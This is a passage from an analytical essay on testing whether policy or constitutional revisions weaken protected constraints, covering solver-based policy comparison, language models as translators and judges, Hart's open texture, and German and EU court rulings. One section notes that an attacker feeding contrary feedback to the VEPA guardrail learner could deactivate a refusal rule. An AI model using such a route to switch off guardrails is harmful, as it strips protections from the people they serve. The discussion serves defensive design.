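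| Mode of the home | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| normal | unlocks | unlocks |
| vacation or lockdown | refuses | refuses |
| missing from the records | unlocks | refuses |

The new policy is slightly stricter than the old one. But the old deny condition has no counterpart among the new ones, so the revision fails the second test and the owner has to approve it by hand. The program would also reject a revision that replaced one guard with two, if the old guard followed from the two together but from neither alone. An SMT solver could show that both revisions are harmless, because it compares whole policies.

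### Checks that don't compare strength

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a program that allows or refuses the actions of an AI agent and learns its rules from feedback. It starts with no rules. After each round, a language model proposes adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging some of them. The "V" in the name stands for "verified", but verification here means two checks on form and consistency:

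- Every rule uses only known fields, operators and values.
- No possible event matches both a rule that allows it and a rule that refuses it.

Neither check compares the strength of the old and new rules. Deleting a rule can't make the remaining rules malformed or create a conflict between them, a fact that Nguyen and colleagues use in their proof that the active rules stay consistent. A revision that deleted every refusal would therefore pass both checks.

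VEPA discourages such revisions by testing them on past examples. It scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on how well it repairs recent mistakes, and again on how well it preserves decisions that used to be correct. It then picks the candidate whose lower score is highest. Suppose one candidate scores 0.7 for repairs and 1 for preservation, while another scores 0.9 for both. VEPA picks the second, although it reverses some correct decisions and the first reverses none. If one of those reversed decisions was a refusal that a protected constraint required, the revision weakens that constraint.

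In one experiment, VEPA's revisions made 3.8% of previously correct decisions incorrect, compared with between 6.6% and 12.7% for the four other learning methods. That is a good result for a program that has to learn from its mistakes, because correcting an unnecessary refusal requires loosening the guardrail. But the figure is an average over recorded examples, so it doesn't rule out new errors on unrecorded events or on events that matter a great deal.

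A rule in VEPA can also become inactive without being edited. Under the default settings, an active rule needs at least 13 supporting examples if none contradict it, or about 32 if one does. A refusal rule with 20 supporting examples would therefore become inactive after one piece of contrary feedback. The events it covered would then go to a fallback, such as a language model, unless another active rule applied. An attacker who could submit feedback might switch off a protection this way.

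VEPA's rules would be easy to compare because each field has a finite list of possible values. A solver could look for an event that the old active rules refused and the new ones allow or leave to the fallback. Designers could run that check for a few protected refusals and let VEPA revise everything else.

### Counting newly allowed requests

When a revision weakens a policy, reviewers may want to know by how much. One measure is the number of requests that satisfy New(x) ∧ ¬Old(x). Finding this number is called model counting, because logicians call a solution of a formula a model. In the university example, this number is 8.

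When a rule matches text, the count may be infinite, so the counter needs a length limit. PolicySummarizer, the tool that compared the 546 pairs, allowed up to 100 characters for AWS policies. Suppose one revision lets the public read every file matching "menus/\*", and another lets the public read a single file called "passwords". ASCII has 95 printable characters, and the limit leaves room for 94 of them after "menus/", so the first revision adds about 95⁹⁴ possible names, while the second adds one. By this count the first revision is far worse, even though it may expose only lunch menus.

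The count also depends on the length limit. If the counter allowed 101 characters, the first number would be about 95 times larger, even though the policy was the same.

Similarity scores can also miss a small change that matters. PolicySummarizer uses a pattern to describe the files a policy allows, and asks a language model to make the pattern shorter and more readable. It then divides the number of names that fit both patterns by the number that fit at least one. If the result is above the user's threshold, it shows the shorter pattern. Suppose a revision newly allows both "menus/\*" and "passwords", and the model shortens this to "menus/\*". The two patterns differ by one name out of 95⁹⁴, so the similarity is practically 1, and the reviewer is shown a pattern that omits "passwords".

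Readable descriptions still help people review policy changes. In a user study, PolicySummarizer raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. For a protected constraint, though, the checker should first run an exact search for forbidden requests, and use the shortened description only to explain the rest of the revision.

The hospital could learn more by counting how many people gain access to records instead of how many requests they could make. "Projective" model counting makes this possible by counting the different values of one attribute and ignoring the others. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) considers what to count in AWS's test for public access. The test assumes that a private policy trusts only a limited number of accounts, networks or users. If it counted each internet address as a separate party, a policy that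 trusted one large office network could look public.

Reviewers who count the people gaining access under a revision also need to judge what that access gives them. A revision that gives 200 nurses access to the cafeteria's accounts may matter less than one that gives a single contractor access to psychiatric records. Reviewers can still use the count to decide which revisions to examine first.

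## Rules written in ordinary language

Software access policies are already written in a formal language, but constitutions, statutes and hospital rules are prose, so someone has to translate the old and new versions into formulas before a program can compare them. The program may then prove that the new formula forbids everything the old one did, but this result applies to the prose only if both translations are right, which the program can't establish by comparing the formulas.

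### From a sentence to a formula

To translate "do not release a record to anyone who is not staff unless the patient has consented", a translator has to make several decisions before she writes any logic:

1. Choose the features that describe a case, such as the recipient's job. A feature she leaves out can't affect the verdict.
2. Decide what each word covers, such as whether an audio recording is a record.
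3. Decide how far words like "only" and "unless" reach.
4. Decide what silence means, for example whether a release that no rule mentions is allowed.

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes an automated way to formalize company policies. A language model extracts context from the policy document, then uses it to write formulas in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for SMT solvers. Those formulas contain the same decisions, whether or not anyone noticed them.

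Much can depend on how a translator reads the word "consented". Suppose every patient gets an admission form that says "I agree that the hospital may share my records where this helps my care". Has a patient who signed it consented to a release that nobody asked her about? A careful translator could defend a general reading, on which any agreement that covers the release counts as consent, or a specific reading, on which only agreement to this particular release counts.

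Now the board replaces "unless the patient has consented" with "unless the patient has signed the admission form". For releases to people who aren't staff, where the release would help the patient's care, the rules compare as follows:

| Signed the form? | Agreed to this release? | Old rule, general reading | Old rule, specific reading | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | allowed | allowed | allowed |
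| yes | no | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| no | yes | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| no | no | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The verdict is "not weaker" on the general reading and "weaker" on the specific reading. The counterexample on the specific reading is a patient who signed the form on admission and whose record goes to an outside clinic without anyone asking her. A solver could correctly prove either verdict, depending on which reading it uses.

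A wrong translation can cause either kind of error, depending on which side of the comparison it is on:

| The formula forbids | In the old constraint | In the new norm set |
|---|---|---|
| more than the prose does | may block a harmless change | may pass a weakening |
| less than the prose does | may pass a weakening | may block a harmless change |

If a cautious translator reads the old constraint as strictly as possible and the new rules as leniently as possible, an unchanged rule can fail when the checker compares it with itself. This is because "consented" would have the specific meaning in the old version and the general meaning in the new one.

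### An audit of translated prohibitions

*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) measures how often people and language models mistranslate prohibitions. The study used five public access policies that exist both as prose and as formal rules. The translators saw only the prose and wrote each apparent prohibition as a formal clause. A program then compared every clause with the formal rules on all possible requests, up to 794,250 for one policy.

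A clause failed if it forbade any request that the policy grants. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati call such a clause "unsound" even though it blocks too much, while the same word usually describes a checker that blocks too little. The table covers clauses from sentences that state a restriction outright, usually with "only". These sentences all come from two of the five policies, because the other three describe only what people may do.

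| Translator | Clauses | Forbade something the policy grants |
|---|---|---|
| one of the two authors | 23 | 16 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 18 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 | 22 (58%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 23 (66%) |

Most failures occurred because translators applied a restriction beyond the part of the policy it covered. For example, one policy states that "only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices", but another rule lets auditors read invoices. Every translator applied "only" too widely, so every clause for this sentence failed. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced 137,454 wrongly forbidden requests and found that other rules granted 97% of them.

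Enforcing a translator's clauses without this check would have refused 16% to 78% of the requests that the two policies grant. A spot check could easily miss such a fault. If a clause wrongly forbids 400 of 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of those 400 about half the time.

In a test for weakening, a protected constraint with this fault would raise false alarms. The checker would report the auditors' access as a loss of protection even though they had always had it. If the overbroad clause is among the new rules, it can hide a real weakening, because the checker will treat requests that people can actually make as forbidden.

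The audit also found the opposite fault in 12 of the 113 clauses from the language models, which applied to no request. As a protected constraint, such a clause would have an empty violation set, so any revision would pass. One sentence restricts "Registered Private Receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the data are unregistered. The translation was faithful, but the model of possible cases was too small, because the rule will matter once a private receiver registers. In a separate test, six clauses used the informal names from the prose instead of the system's own terms, and none matched anything. A checker can catch both problems by requiring the old constraint to forbid at least one possible case.

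These checks would not catch a clause that forbids only half of what its source sentence forbids, and in a protected constraint that error lets a weakening change pass. The audit also treats the formal rules as correct, but a constitution or hospital rule that exists only as prose has no formal rules to check a translation against.

### Language models as translators

*Know Your Limits* (2026) tested language models on legal reasoning by having them write code for an SMT solver. The models got up to three rounds to repair code that didn't run. Claude's final answers were wrong 25.5% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.7%. DeepSeek produced no usable code in 23.6% of cases. All of Claude's code was usable, so its mistakes had no visible sign.

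Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuild each policy from its explanation alone. Models that reason step by step before answering rebuilt an equivalent policy in 36.0% to 93.7% of cases, depending on the model, and other models did so in 15.4% to 45.8%. The best result came from Grok 3, a model from early 2025, so current models may do better.

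The reasoning models also predicted whether each policy would allow each of 20 test requests. They were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, since each policy allowed half the requests. A model can therefore describe a policy fluently and still be poor at finding the request that shows that a revision weakens it.

These error rates include both translations that are too strict and ones that are too lenient, so they don't show how often a checker would pass a weakening. Some typical mistakes are too lenient. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a model told to let developers read "project files" allows access to everything whose name starts with "project-", instead of only the contents of the folder "project-data". If that policy became the standard for later revisions, the checker would accept access that the written rule never granted.

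*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses a round trip to detect translation errors when there is no correct translation to compare with. A model turns a rule into a formula, the formula back into prose, and that prose into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. By a separate measure, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. Failure is therefore a useful warning. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model that interprets "consented" in the general sense every time will produce two matching formulas without revealing that another reading exists.

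Edge SkillGuard's compiled policies all matched their references in the end, but they concerned measurable things such as the age of a sensor reading. Translating ordinary language into formal statements is difficult even in mathematics, where terms are precise. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one standard collection and 38.5% in another. The best language models correctly judged whether a translation was faithful on 86% of 859 expert-labelled items.

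*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) adds that a statement can have several correct translations, and that a translation that passes formal checks may still be wrong. Reviewers therefore have to compare the formula with the prose. Showing them example cases also helps, because a board member who can't read the formula can still say whether a patient who signed only the admission form should be protected.

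### Language models as judges of strictness

A guardian could skip the translation and ask a language model which of two texts is stricter. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It tested how models judge whether a scenario breaks any of the 57 rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Each model judged every rule twice, with the rule shown once alone and once alongside the others. Depending on the model, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and models were more lenient when they saw the full set. The affected rules include a top-level one about acting within an agreed scope of autonomy.

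The protected-part test compares the old constraint alone with the whole new norm set. A model might judge the constraint strictly by itself and leniently inside the new set, and so report a weakening when no rule has changed. Showing the model the full set on both sides of the comparison would remove that false alarm, but the model might then excuse the same violation both times and miss a real loss. If the model also enforces the rules, adding harmless rules could make it more lenient about the protected one, even though the text of that rule stays the same.

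Small changes in tone can also make a rule stricter or more lenient. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tests models with two versions of a policy that cover the same six categories of unsafe behaviour. The strict version uses phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and requires the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient version uses "should avoid" and "where reasonable", and leans towards "safe". A translator who recorded only the six categories would give both versions the same formula, and a solver would classify them as equivalent.

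Models can also look for counterexamples when rules are written in prose. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model two versions of a policy and asks for three short scenarios that comply with the first but violate the second. To check whether a revision weakens a constraint, the new version should go first and the old one second. Any scenario that really fits is then a counterexample, because the new version allows something the old one prohibited. But the prompt asks for three scenarios whether or not any exist, so a model may invent them for two equivalent rules. If a model finds none, that doesn't prove the revision harmless.

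People can also compare the texts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), seven annotators judged whether a program's rewordings of five rules for AI systems had substantially shifted their meaning. Under one of the paper's two criteria, a rewording counted as faithful if a majority of the annotators gave it the top score. That is reasonable for comparing methods of rewording, but it lets a rewording pass even if three of the seven object. A guardian should ask those three for a case where the rewording weakens the rule, because one valid case is enough to show that it does, even if the other four annotators disagree. The annotators' question also doesn't distinguish weakening a rule from making it stricter, since both shift its meaning.

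### Open texture

Better translators would reduce these errors, but some disputes would remain. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart said drafters can't prevent this because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. When such a case arises, an official has to choose, and the choice settles a question the rule left open.

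If Hart is right, some questions about weakening have no answer until somebody interprets the words. Suppose a program starts writing two-line summaries of patients' files, and the hospital adds "a summary is not a record" to its rules. The amendment weakens the old rule if summaries already counted as records, and otherwise only confirms what was already true. But if nobody had decided whether they counted, and the old rule's words and purpose supported both readings, then on Hart's view the old rule had no fixed violation set to compare with the new one.

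The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He held that even a hard case usually has a right answer, which is the one that best fits the legal system's past decisions and the principles that justify them. But finding that answer takes legal and moral judgement, so its existence would not help a program that compares formulas.

### Comparing under every admissible reading

There is a good reply to part of this problem. The checker doesn't have to choose a reading if it can run the comparison under each admissible one, using the same reading for a word on both sides unless the amendment changes it. An unchanged rule then always passes. With the two readings of "consented", three possible replacements for "unless the patient has consented" compare as follows:

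| New wording | General reading | Specific reading |
|---|---|---|
| "unless the patient has agreed in writing to this release" | not weaker | not weaker |
| "unless the patient has signed the admission form" | not weaker | weaker |
| "unless the patient has objected to secrecy or said nothing" | weaker | weaker |

Only the admission-form wording needs someone to interpret it. The checker can report the two readings and the case where they differ, so the board has a much narrower question to answer than "does this weaken the rule?" If ten words have two readings each, there are 1,024 combinations, but a solver doesn't have to try them one by one. It can treat the choice of reading as another unknown and search for a reading and a counterexample together.

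The method is only as good as its list of readings. Somebody has to decide which readings are admissible, and people will disagree about that too. Because of open texture, the list is also never finished. Before automatic summaries existed, for example, nobody would have listed a reading of "record" that covers them. The method is still clearly better than a single translation, because it shows where people are known to disagree. When the readings lead to different verdicts, the overall verdict should be "unknown" until someone with authority chooses between them.

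### A court on a constitutional core

When readings of a rule differ, a court has to give a verdict. In a 1970 wiretapping case, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether an amendment violated the eternity clause. Taiwan's judiciary hosts a Chinese translation of the ruling, *【監聽案】判決*.

Article 10 of Germany's Basic Law protects the privacy of letters, post and telecommunications, and allows restrictions only on the basis of a statute. In 1968 parliament added a sentence about restrictions that protect the democratic order or the security of the state. A statute may provide that "the person concerned shall not be notified of the restriction" in these cases (English wording as quoted in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, a later judgment of the European Court of Human Rights). It may also replace review by the courts with review by bodies that parliament appoints. The government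 of the state of Hesse challenged the amendment, as did several judges and lawyers.

The majority first interpreted the amendment in the light of the rest of the constitution, and read several conditions into it:

- The authorities must notify the person afterwards if this no longer endangers the purpose of the surveillance or the security of the state.
- They need concrete grounds for suspicion, and must have exhausted other means of investigation.
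- The body that replaces the courts must be independent and its review as effective as theirs.

The majority then compared this narrowed amendment with the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which the eternity clause protects. In their view, the clause forbids parliament to abandon those principles, but not to modify them in special situations for evident and sound reasons. They found that secret surveillance under these conditions showed no contempt for anyone's worth as a person, and that independent review outside the courts was compatible with the separation of powers. The court upheld the amendment by five votes to three, but struck down part of the implementing statute because it ruled out notification even when notification would do no harm.

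In *不同意見書* ("dissenting opinion"), the three dissenters, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp, thought the court should compare the same principles with everything the amendment's text permitted parliament to do, including secret surveillance of people under no suspicion. They also applied a stricter test. Because the eternity clause forbids amendments that "affect" the principles, they considered an amendment in violation if it even partly disregarded a principle in one area of individual freedom. Otherwise, they argued, parliament could erode the principles step by step. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, this was its first dissenting opinion.

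Suppose the security service tapped a woman's telephone by mistake and never told her, even though the operation is over and telling her would harm nobody. The amendment's wording lets a statute permit this, but the majority's reading forbids it. A checker would therefore report her case as allowed by the amendment unless it also applied the majority's conditions. Those conditions appear nowhere in the text of Article 10, but *Klass and Others v. Germany* explains that they bind the authorities. A checker therefore needs the court's judgments in its norm set as well as the constitution.

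A mechanical comparison would also have missed what the judges disagreed about. Before the amendment, people could challenge surveillance in court, and afterwards some could not. If access to the courts had been the protected constraint, the amendment would have counted as weakening it under any version of the subset test. The majority accepted the loss because they held that Article 20 doesn't include the fullest possible access to the courts, while the dissenters held that it does. A program could have compared the rules only after somebody had settled that question. The majority also made an allowance for sound reasons, which the subset test doesn't, because a change fails the test if even one case is lost.

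The dissenters warned that later amendments might allow hidden microphones in homes without recourse to the courts. Parliament amended the constitution in 1998 to allow acoustic surveillance of homes in criminal investigations, but required a judge's order. In Bundesverfassungsgericht (2004), the same court under its German name also found this amendment compatible with the eternity clause, but held that surveillance must never infringe the core of private life.

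### A court on going backwards

A non-regression rule forbids a legislature from reducing existing protection. In *Repubblika* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied such a rule to the appointment of judges in Malta. The association Repubblika had argued that the prime minister's power over appointments threatened judicial independence.

From 1964 to 2016, Malta's prime minister could choose any judicial candidate who met the constitution's requirements, such as 12 years of professional experience for the higher courts. Malta joined the European Union under those rules. In 2016 it created a committee to evaluate candidates. The prime minister could still choose somebody else, but then had to give reasons to parliament and, except for the post of chief justice, publish them in the official gazette.

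The court held that a member state may not amend its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law, including judicial independence. It compared the 2016 rules with the earlier ones and found that the committee strengthened judicial independence. A formal checker would probably reach the same result, because the reform kept the old requirements and added new duties. The checker would also have to examine the rules on the committee's own independence, as the court did.

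The rules at accession were the same as the rules just before the reform, so the court didn't have to decide which set to compare the reform with.

Malta would have easily passed a test of non-regression alone, because its old rules put so few limits on the prime minister. The court therefore also asked whether the new rules could raise legitimate doubts about the independence of the judges appointed. It found that they did not, provided that the prime minister overrides the committee only in "quite exceptional circumstances" and strictly complies with the duty to give reasons. A prime minister who always rejected the committee's advice and always published reasons would follow the wording of the Maltese constitution but fail the court's condition. A checker that compared only the old and new texts would miss this failure, because it depends on how often the prime minister overrides the committee.
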